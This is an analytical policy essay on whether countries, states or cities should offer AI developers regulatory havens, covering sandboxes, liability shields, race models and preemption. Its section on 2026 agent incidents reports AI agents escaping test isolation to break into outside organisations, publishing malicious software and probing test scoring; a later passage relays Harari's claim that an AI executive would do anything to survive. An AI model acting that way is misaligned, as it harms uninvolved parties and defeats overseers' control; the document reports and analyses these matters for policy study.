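The last of the six arguments assumes that strict rules will move AI development without stopping it. Whichever country hosts the developers will influence what they build and who gets to use it, so it would be better for a friendly democracy to welcome them than for a rival to do so. Human Progress says that if the United States regulates heavily, "We'll just watch it happen somewhere else." In an article that Kraus quotes, Cruz warned that Chinese leadership in AI would risk "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion".

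The first claim is a factual one about what companies would do, so it needs evidence. Democracies are better hosts because their courts, legislators and journalists can find out what a developer is doing and stop it if necessary. Even if the first claim is true, a democracy that promises not to regulate gives up much of this advantage. It would still be less likely than a dictatorship to take over a model and use it to watch its own citizens, but it might know no more about the model's safety than a dictatorship's neighbours would know about a model developed there.

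Kraus adds that some rules help a country compete. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, is a complex law that few people would call deregulation. A bill would require advanced chips to report their location, so the government could enforce export controls. He also thinks direct limits on AI companies might increase public trust and so lead more people to use their products.

The argument also supports fewer havens than its proponents might like. It does not extend to the United Arab Emirates, which Human Progress recommends, because the country is not a democracy. It also gives the US government a reason to keep developers at home rather than send them to a friendly country. The remaining case is for a haven with conditions, hosted by a democratic government that knows what developers are building and can intervene.

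### Sanctuaries for laboratories

Alex Petropoulos, a political commentator, made an early proposal for such a haven on the British website ConservativeHome in May 2023. He thought laboratories cut corners on safety because each feared a competitor would make the next breakthrough. He proposed bringing researchers from competing laboratories together in "AI Development Sanctuaries", along with people who work on AI safety. They would see each other every day and learn to trust one another, and their companies might then feel able to slow down. Monitoring them would also be easier in one place. He hoped the sanctuaries would prepare the laboratories for a later stage, when some would stop their own projects and help the leader, as OpenAI's charter already committed it to do in some circumstances.

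Petropoulos suggested the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, as a site for a sanctuary. The government would overrule planning objections so that builders could quickly put up housing, data centres and power stations. He also wanted to guarantee the sanctuaries "immunity from any single government", to stop countries from competing for laboratories or seizing their technology for military use. He did not say how a laboratory would apply, what it would have to report or when its privileges would end.

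The promise of immunity undermines the promised monitoring, because someone has to be able to act on what the monitors find. The host country's government is the obvious candidate. A group of governments could do it instead, but Petropoulos didn't propose one. Living close together may not be enough to create trust, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco and still compete fiercely. Ball also warns that companies could break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, and says that a third party would have to handle the exchange.

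The planning part of the proposal is more promising. Data centres need permits more urgently than they need relief from AI law, and a government can attach safety terms to a permit. Ball mentions a plan by two American researchers to relax federal permitting for large data centres if the owners meet strict cybersecurity requirements, and he calls it "eminently achievable".

### Certified standards in exchange for legal protection

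Any state or country could adopt Ball's own proposal and would then become a haven for developers who accept audits. The proposal concerns tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. Ball wants to settle who pays when a customer misuses a model, for example to commit fraud.

He thinks courts would handle this badly. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argues that AI will be as basic to the economy as phone service. Courts often ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Because people can use intelligence for almost anything, a developer could arguably foresee almost every misuse. Judges and juries with no expertise would then set safety standards for the whole industry, one unusual case at a time.

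Under his alternative, a legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several private bodies to write safety and security standards. These bodies must have technical expertise and be independent of the industry. A developer can choose one of them and apply for certification. The body checks that the developer meets its standards and audits the developer every year. While the certificate is valid, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm from misuse by others.

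All other law would stay in place, including consumer protection, civil rights and environmental law. A developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, including harm from a model that escapes during testing. The developer would lose its protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would have no fixed end date, but it would end if the private body withdrew the certificate or the commission revoked that body's licence.

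This design uses the idea that regulators improve when their customers can leave, and it adds a safeguard. Developers could switch to the most lenient body, but if the commission found it negligent, every developer it had certified would lose protection at once, including those that had done nothing wrong, which would give developers a reason to avoid a lax body. The threat may not be very credible, though. If most of the large developers used the same body, a government that wanted to keep them would be reluctant to expose them all to lawsuits on the same day.

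The protection could leave victims uncompensated. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using an AI model could sue only the fraudster, who may be abroad or have no money. Ball points out that the present system already serves victims poorly, since only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches them. In the federal programme for vaccine injuries, an estimated 85% reaches them. But that programme exists to compensate people, and his outline includes no equivalent for AI. He offers two compromises. A legislature could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Or it could let victims sue but have the court presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The second would be fairer to victims, but Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join.

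### Supervised waivers

Governments have also designed waivers that they grant one company at a time. Cruz introduced the most ambitious version in September 2025, the SANDBOX Act. He said that it would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete" within limits for safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. The bill's text, which the legislation database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), sets out these steps:

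1. A company with a US business, or plans to set one up, applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It names each federal rule that it wants the government to waive or modify, and explains the risks and how it will reduce them.
2. Within 14 days the White House office sends the application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it doesn't reply, the office presumes that it has no objection.
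3. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director of the White House office, who can overrule the agency.
4. The company signs an agreement that lists the waived rules and the safety terms. It must tell consumers that it is taking part and that they can still sue.
5. The company reports any incident that harms consumers within 72 hours. It also files written reports near the start, middle and end of the waiver.
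6. The waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. If it breaks the agreement and doesn't correct the problem, the director can end the waiver early.

The bill covers nearly all federal agency rules, but Kraus points out that it can't waive federal statutes, state laws or consumers' existing rights to sue. It would therefore do little for a frontier developer, who would still have to comply with California's SB 53. It would mainly benefit companies that use AI in regulated industries. The US Chamber of Commerce, for instance, wants to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain.

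Ryan Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, supports sandboxes but criticises the one proposed in this bill. He thinks a sandbox should mainly help regulators learn, and that the bill focuses too much on jobs, gives the White House too much power and allows waivers that are too broad and too long. The bill's text supports his first point. Its four stated purposes cover AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and none of them is learning about risk.

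The bill does provide a way to turn waivers into permanent changes to the rules. Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which Congress could approve by simple majority. But the list could include any rule the director thought Congress should repeal "for any reason", whether or not a company had tested a waiver of it. The director could also propose waivers himself and, as Kraus notes, decide the appeal if an agency refused them. These powers help explain why the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, calls the bill a mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

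Cruz's bill has poor prospects. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless the outgoing Congress passes the bill in its last weeks, Cruz will have to reintroduce it and persuade the new majority.

Utah already has a working programme. Its director, Zachary Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he wanted innovators to proceed "without waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out". A company that uses AI in the state, or wants to, applies to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, but the agency that regulates the industry has to take part, according to the office's *Frequently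 Asked Questions*. The first agreement lasts up to 12 months, and Utah Code's *Program extension* (2026) allows one 12-month extension. The Utah Code also makes research into the risks and benefits of AI a purpose of the programme, something Nabil finds missing from the SANDBOX Act.

The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a health technology company. Since January 2026 its AI system has been able to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, if a licensed professional originally prescribed the drug. On 20 April the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter strongly recommending that the office suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and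 OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The dispute shows a practical advantage of supervised waivers. The doctors knew which company had an exemption and which office had granted it, and that office could end the pilot. In an unconditional haven, they would have had no agreement to challenge. But the pilot had been running for three months when they wrote, so supervision did not ensure that the experts agreed before patients took part.

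The EU's sandboxes are the strictest of these programmes. They are mainly for companies preparing to sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants. A company applies to a national authority, agrees a plan and tests its system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. Ahern explains that the authority can't relax the legal rules during the test, and that completing the test doesn't create a legal presumption that the system complies with the AI Act. The company gets guidance and protection from some fines, and the authority writes a report on the results. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026.

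Ahern suspects that companies may not find this worth the trouble, especially if they worry about revealing confidential information to a regulator. The SANDBOX Act has the opposite problem, since it offers companies more relief but leaves agencies less control. Ahern also warns that national authorities may interpret the AI Act differently, which would let companies choose the sandbox that suits them best. The EU would then have a small version of the competition between governments that Human Progress recommends.

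## The safety and governance case against a haven

When governments compete for developers, each has reason to ignore harm outside its borders. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Howard pointed out has links to OpenAI and Google, gives externalities as a reason for governments to oversee AI development. A haven makes the problem worse because its government collects rent from the developers it regulates.

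### A worked example

A country can gain from hosting an activity that leaves the world as a whole worse off, if most of the potential damage would fall on other countries. Suppose, using invented figures, that hosting earns a country $2 billion a year and carries a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the world loses $8 billion a year on average after counting the host's gain. But if the host would suffer only 1% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and it still gains by hosting. A host that considered only its own gains and losses would accept any yearly chance of disaster below 20%.

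A 1% share of the damage is a high estimate for Argentina, which has less than 1% of the world's population and output. A host that bore a quarter of the damage would count $2.5 billion in losses and refuse. The countries with the most reason to offer a haven are therefore those that would bear little of the damage, which makes them poor judges of whether a haven would be good for the world.

The same arithmetic applies to a single safety rule. Suppose audits would halve the danger but cost the host $0.5 billion a year in lost business. They would reduce expected damage by $5 billion a year worldwide, but by only $0.05 billion a year for the host. A government that considered only the host's costs and benefits would waive the audits.

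The result depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that only the host benefits. If the activity also brought foreigners more than $8 billion a year, perhaps through new medicines, the world would gain overall, even though the host acted only in its own interest. Many supporters of AI development expect benefits far larger than that. A host that ignores foreign harm also ignores foreign benefits, so in principle it could reject projects that would benefit the world overall.

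The example also treats the 1% annual probability as known. If it were 0.2%, the expected damage would equal the host's gain, and no existing data could distinguish the two probabilities.

The case against a haven also depends on the haven adding to the danger. If the developer would otherwise run the same project in California with a 0.8% chance of disaster, the haven is responsible only for the extra 0.2 percentage points, an expected loss of $2 billion a year. But much of the host's $2 billion gain would then be business taken from California, so the world would benefit little from the move.

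Finally, nobody makes the host or the developer pay for the damage. If courts could collect full damages, the developer would have to take them into account wherever it worked. But $1 trillion in damage is more than Argentina produces in a year, and the developer's shares would not be worth much after such a disaster.

### Why developers may not be careful enough

A developer has an incentive to be careful because a disaster would ruin it too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition can weaken that incentive.

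In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, and it equals the probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

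A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss. This gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if the formula gives more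 than 1.

More teams therefore mean less precaution. A team in a crowded race probably won't win anyway, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous. Greater enmity has the same effect because it raises the value of overtaking a rival. With μ set at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
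| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

However, extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no government and no legal minimum for safety. Adding a minimum shows where a haven could matter. Two teams with μ and e both at 1 would each prefer a safety level below 0.8, so if the law requires at least 0.8, both choose 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If one team moves to a haven while the other stays at 0.8, the mover's best choice is about 0.69. It then wins about 61% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 27%. If both teams move, the chance of disaster returns to 50%.

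These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that one winner takes everything, and that each team chooses once and can't react to the others. The extension also assumes that the legal minimum works, which would be hard to achieve with a real law. A haven that offers newcomers little, as Argentina's does, would add few teams to the race and would mainly remove the minimum.

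Later models keep the central idea but change the details. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race to build AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) even though they expect to lose by achieving it. They also show that if the industry's resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms moves money from safety to speed.

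Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the externality argument to the developers themselves. In the model, three laboratories each want to arrive first, and each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. They get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing they spend on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model estimates how much a common rule might achieve if the danger were that high, and isn't evidence that it is.

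*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back still is. Self-interested firms could therefore restrain themselves without a regulator. Restraint becomes harder when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

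In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. They can't punish a rival for speeding up, so knowing that the rival is close only tempts them to cut precautions. Frontier developers release new models every few months and watch one another closely, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's game. If that game is the better comparison, a haven without disclosure rules would make voluntary restraint harder.

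There is little evidence from real behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in a short, artificial race. Its main findings came from exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. It also tested risks to the players, while the case against a haven is mostly about risks to other people.

### The agent incidents of 2026

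In July 2026, AI agents harmed outsiders during tests at two American developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

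METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

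The victim therefore made the first attack public, and the developers then disclosed their own part. Probably no AI law required them to tell the public. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines mostly as those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that injured nobody probably doesn't qualify, and the state office that receives the reports doesn't have to publish them. Reports of serious incidents under EU law also go to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Hugging Face may have had a separate duty under privacy law if the attackers reached personal data.

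The incidents make the externality argument less hypothetical. Organisations that had no part in the tests, and no say in how developers ran them, suffered break-ins over the internet. The same thing could happen across a national border, so moving the test to Patagonia would not protect a company in Paris.

The break-ins don't show that a haven would be more dangerous than California. Both developers have their headquarters in San Francisco, where SB 53 had been in force for months, and nobody has a comparable record from an unregulated place. A haven's supporters could point out that the rules didn't prevent the break-ins. Its opponents could answer that the rules were never likely to prevent them, because they mostly require developers to write plans and report accidents.

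### A host that cannot inspect its guest

A government that can send inspectors doesn't have to rely on voluntary disclosure, but inspection takes expertise and bargaining power. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go undetected. They recommend registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators at least know what developers are doing. A host that waives all of these would have to find out what developers are doing by itself.

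Even New York City has had trouble getting AI companies to answer its questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear at a city council hearing in October 2026 after the speaker's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and the speaker, Julie Menin, said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. New York is a rich market with its own lawyers and courts. A province that had spent years attracting one large investor would find it much harder to threaten that investor.

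One example of the imbalance is in Chubut, Patagonia, where the Polish company Green Capital plans a $3 billion data centre. The Associated Press calculates that, at full use, it would consume about 2.7 times as much electricity in a year as the city of Buenos Aires did in 2025. The company has not yet disclosed how much water the centre would need or what share of its electricity would come from gas. A provincial official said, "For us, it is all a benefit, and we give nothing up," but Cristina Gibón, who lives in nearby Trelew, complained of "so little information".

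Water and gas are easy to inspect because any competent engineer can measure them. Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder, because inspectors need people who can test it and a developer that gives them access. The host could ask another government or an outside auditor to do the testing, but its haven would then impose conditions on developers.

Employees are another source of information. At the New York hearing, former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies, according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). They chose to leave and speak, so they may not be typical. But legislators can weigh such testimony only if employees feel free to give it, and fewer would in a haven that waived whistleblower protection.

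### Residents as test subjects

Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba, compares Argentina's offer with drug trials in poor countries. Without rules, he told the Associated Press, the country would become "a laboratory", like the places where companies test strange drugs they can't test at home. In the Spanish report by América TeVé, he adds that very strong regulation in rich countries prevents companies from testing the drugs there.

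The comparison fits testing AI on residents better than it fits training models. If a company tried out an AI doctor, a lending system or an automated company on Argentines because other countries would not allow it, residents would take the risk first and foreigners would learn from the results. But a model that escaped from a data centre near Trelew would be no more dangerous to people there than to people elsewhere, although local people would still bear the demands on water and power.

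Patients in a properly run trial can read about the risks and refuse to take part, but residents of a haven could only vote. The foreigners who would bear most of the damage in the worked example have no vote in Argentina, so Milei could answer this objection only for Argentines, who elected him and can vote for someone else.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a government from acting against serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, a host that promised to have no AI rules would breach its duties to people everywhere. But they concede that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires, so a host is unlikely to feel bound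 by it soon.

### Companies that nobody can jail

In passages translated in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026), Harari also criticized Argentina's plan for AI-run companies by predicting that they would become experts in legal loopholes and in regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity where the rules suit it best. He argued that a human chief executive cares about the firm but cares more about staying out of prison, while an AI chief executive would care only about the firm and might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because it would not survive it.

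Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company for making Amsterdam a centre of world trade. Harari answered that the consequences were most severe in Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, which the company burned in 1619 and replaced with Batavia, the seat of its Asian empire. He warned that a country that gave AIs legal personality risked becoming an "AI state", where non-human corporations would in effect rule the people.

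According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, Milei wrote in reply that nobody can jail an ordinary corporation either, but courts deter corporations with fines, seizure of assets and dissolution. He argued that these penalties would also deter an AI agent that valued its survival. He added that AI-run businesses may appear whatever the law says, and that legal recognition would give the authorities an entity they could fine.

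Milei and Harari both assume an AI that fears the end of its company, but Milei expects the fear to make it cautious, while Harari expects it to become desperate. Human businesses react in both ways, depending on how close they are to failure. Neither man considers that an owner could escape a fine cheaply by letting a company with few assets fail and registering another. A fine would deter that owner only if he could be made to pay it with his own money.

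*Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas*, by Bubola and Politi, reports that the revised draft requires a human with final legal responsibility. That may not be enough for a conviction. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer, told Letra P in *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros* that criminal law punishes intention, and a person who let an agent run the company and never knew what it was doing may have intended nothing. Congress could make it an offence to leave an agent unsupervised, but that would itself be an AI rule.

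*Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (Irish Times, 2026) argues that Harari overlooks how far ordinary corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, pursuing profit regardless of the harm to people. That is a fair criticism of his claim that history offers no analogy, but it isn't much comfort, since governments spent centuries developing company, labour and environmental law to restrain those corporations.

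### What supporters of a haven can answer

Supporters can first reply that a country without AI rules still has other laws. Bubola and Politi quote Milei promising at the UN not to regulate AI "preventively". Fraud and computer intrusion would remain crimes, and people could still sue for damages. Foreign courts could act too, if the developer had assets or customers in their countries.

This is a good answer for ordinary harm. If an AI system cheats a hundred customers, a court can order compensation afterwards, and the prospect of paying it may make the developer careful. The answer works less well if nobody can trace the harm to its source, and it fails if a disaster is too large to compensate. The $1 trillion loss in the example is too large, so the externality argument remains largely intact.

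Supporters also say that developers fear for their reputations. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, because the public and regulators would turn on the industry. At the New York hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that companies should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

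The fear is probably real, and a developer in a haven would still feel it because most of its customers are elsewhere. It may also help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' break-ins. But concern for reputation restrains a developer only when outsiders can find out what happened, and Hugging Face had already disclosed a break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. Half of the expert's argument also depends on regulators who can retaliate, and a developer in a haven would have less to fear from the local regulator.

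The hardest reply for opponents of a haven to answer is that existing rules may do little about the gravest risks, so waiving them would reduce safety only slightly. Druzin and colleagues, who want more regulation, wrote in 2025 that the EU's AI Act did not directly confront the risk of human extinction. Since then, the EU's duties for the most capable models and California's SB 53 have taken effect, but they mainly require testing, documentation, security and reporting, and don't limit how fast developers may build more capable models.

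Gan's model suggests that this omission matters. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety, five times the assumed level, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan also expects little from the White House accord of September 2026, because it audits safety without limiting speed. On these assumptions, a developer that left San Francisco for an unregulated country would avoid some paperwork and perhaps some useful scrutiny, but nothing that had slowed it much.

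Opponents can accept this about today's rules and still object to Milei's promise, because it also covers future rules. If governments ever agreed on a common limit on speed, the rule that helps most in Gan's model, Argentina could join them only by breaking that promise.

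## Whether a city or state can grant the exemption and keep its promise

Milei has made his promise only in speeches, so Argentina could break it without violating any law. A haven can make a reliable offer only if its government can waive the rules that developers object to and stop later governments from restoring them. Whether it can waive the rules depends on who made them, and most constitutions deliberately make it difficult to bind later governments. An American city can waive very little, while a national government can waive almost all of its own law but has trouble binding its successors.

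### What an American city can waive

American cities get their powers from their states. Many states grant "home rule", which lets a city legislate on local matters without asking the state's permission. Indiana's Home Rule Act gives cities any power that the state has not denied them or given to another body. A state can still take a subject away from its cities by passing a law on it, and Congress can take a subject away from both. This displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's is called preemption.

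Indiana has repeatedly preempted local policy in Bloomington, a university city. City leaders and a local group began working on a plastic shopping bag ban in 2014, but state legislation ended the effort, according to Brackney's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do*. Indiana also forbids its cities to regulate the ownership, possession or carrying of firearms. After a shooting in the city centre in autumn 2026, Mayor Kerry Thomson complained that Bloomington couldn't keep guns out of its own public events, although a private landowner could, Indiana Public Media reported in *Another shooting on Kirkwood Ave., more frustration from city on legal limitations* (2026). In 2019 an earlier mayor closed the farmers' market for two weeks because he could not ban the guns that protesters were carrying there.

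In these cases the city wanted stricter rules than the state. A city that wanted looser rules would be in a weaker position. A home-rule city can often pass its own law where the state has none, at least until the state legislature overrides it, but it can never repeal a state law. It can speed up its own permits, change its zoning and cut whatever local taxes the state lets it control. These concessions may be valuable to the owner of a data centre, but none exempts a developer from a state's AI law, federal copyright law or lawsuits.

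### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

Bloomington has tried to use its home-rule powers to keep out one kind of AI. On 4 November 2026 its council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to ban the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within the city. The sponsor, Dave Rollo, defines this as an autonomous system that outperforms people in virtually every mental field and improves its own technology without continuous human supervision. No such system exists yet. According to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the ordinance is a temporary measure in the absence of state and federal law, and the city could enforce it with civil penalties or by referring violations to the county prosecutor.

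Rollo argues that the city has authority to act because neither Indiana nor Congress has legislated on the subject. This is a reasonable reading of home rule, but the city would still struggle to enforce the ban. RedState (2026), a conservative website that opposes the ban, points out that a company could keep every server outside Indiana and still break the law by letting someone in Bloomington use its app. A police officer who saw the app on a laptop could not test the software behind it. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ordinance to a ban on drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know which drugs those were (Indiana Public Media, *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*).

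Rollo conceded that the city can't currently enforce the ban and that a fine of $2,500 a day wouldn't matter to OpenAI. He hopes hundreds of cities will pass similar laws and force state and national legislators to take the subject seriously. A city that declared itself open to AI might have a similar effect by showing investors and legislators that it was on their side, but no developer could use the declaration as a defence in court.

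Reports differ on what repealing Bloomington's ban would require. According to RedState, scientists would have to agree with 99.9999% certainty that the technology was safe, and more than 95% of registered voters would have to approve. Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed the 95% requirement and possible fines for users before the final vote. The local report is more likely to be right because it describes specific changes to the draft and quotes Rollo on the decision to spare users, while RedState may have relied on the text from before the amendments.

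Even if the 95% requirement survived, it probably would not work. Registered voters who stay home count against repeal, so even a unanimous vote for repeal would fail at 70% turnout. According to RedState, the Home Rule Act requires a city to get express permission from the legislature to conduct an election. A later council could presumably repeal the whole ordinance, including the 95% requirement, by an ordinary vote. A city's promise of permanent freedom from AI rules would have the same problem, since one council has no obvious way to bind the next.

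Thomson announced on 19 November that she would veto the ordinance. She doubted the city had the authority to regulate the technology and asked how it would identify violations. She called the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" (Indiana Public Media, *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*). She also feared the ban would discourage investment in Bloomington, although Rollo insisted it would not affect local companies or the university.

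An override needs six votes from the nine-member council, so the ordinance could lose one of its seven supporters and still pass. The council could first vote on an override at its 2 December meeting, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026). No override had been reported by 4 December. After the veto, Rollo told Askins he was optimistic about writing a version the mayor could sign.

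### States and the executive order of December 2025

A state can offer more than a city. It can repeal its own AI law, relax its liability rules and, like Utah, waive state rules for particular companies. But it can't waive federal law or the laws of other states. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply with SB 53 if California could show that the law covered the developer's business in California.

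President Trump has tried to remove state AI laws from above. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order has four main parts:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce must identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy, and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.
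- Federal officials must draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, must explain when existing federal law displaces state AI laws.

The draft law would leave states some powers. The law firm Moore & Van Allen says the exceptions include child safety, most rules on data centres, and the state's own purchase and use of AI.

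The order does not repeal any state law. A president can tell federal officials what to do, but only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can displace a valid state law. If a state and the federal government disagree about whether that has happened, a court decides. A developer that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order therefore could not use the order as a defence if California sued it.

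A year later, the order has not led to a preemption statute. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC voted 2–0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's original AI Act if the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over the original Act before Colorado replaced it. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, although the governor had already expressed doubts about the Act when he signed it in 2024.

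In October 2026, a Justice Department memorandum created a Super Intelligence Task Force to take over the work of the earlier AI task force, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. The new body coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI and also deals with fraud and foreign misuse, so challenging state laws is now one of several tasks.

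The order has more influence through money and the threat of lawsuits than through direct legal effect. Many states are still resisting. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development and leave state AI laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

Congress could settle the matter, but probably not in a way that helps a state become a haven. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep or add laws that protect people more than the federal law does and would displace weaker ones. Neither version would let a state excuse a developer from the federal duties, so within the United States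 only the federal government could offer a haven from them.

### Three routes to a freedom city

Supporters of freedom cities have therefore proposed bringing in federal power through federal legislation, the use of federal land, and compacts between states. The table shows which laws each approach could displace.

| Route | Federal law | State law | What it can't displace |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act of Congress | Any statute or agency rule that Congress chooses to waive in the city | State laws on subjects within Congress's powers, if Congress preempts them | The Constitution and foreign law |
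| Federal land without new legislation | None, beyond waivers that existing statutes already allow | Usually little; much more in a federal enclave | Federal statutes |
| A compact between states | None, unless Congress agrees to it by law | The laws of the states that join, as far as the compact provides | The laws of states outside the compact |

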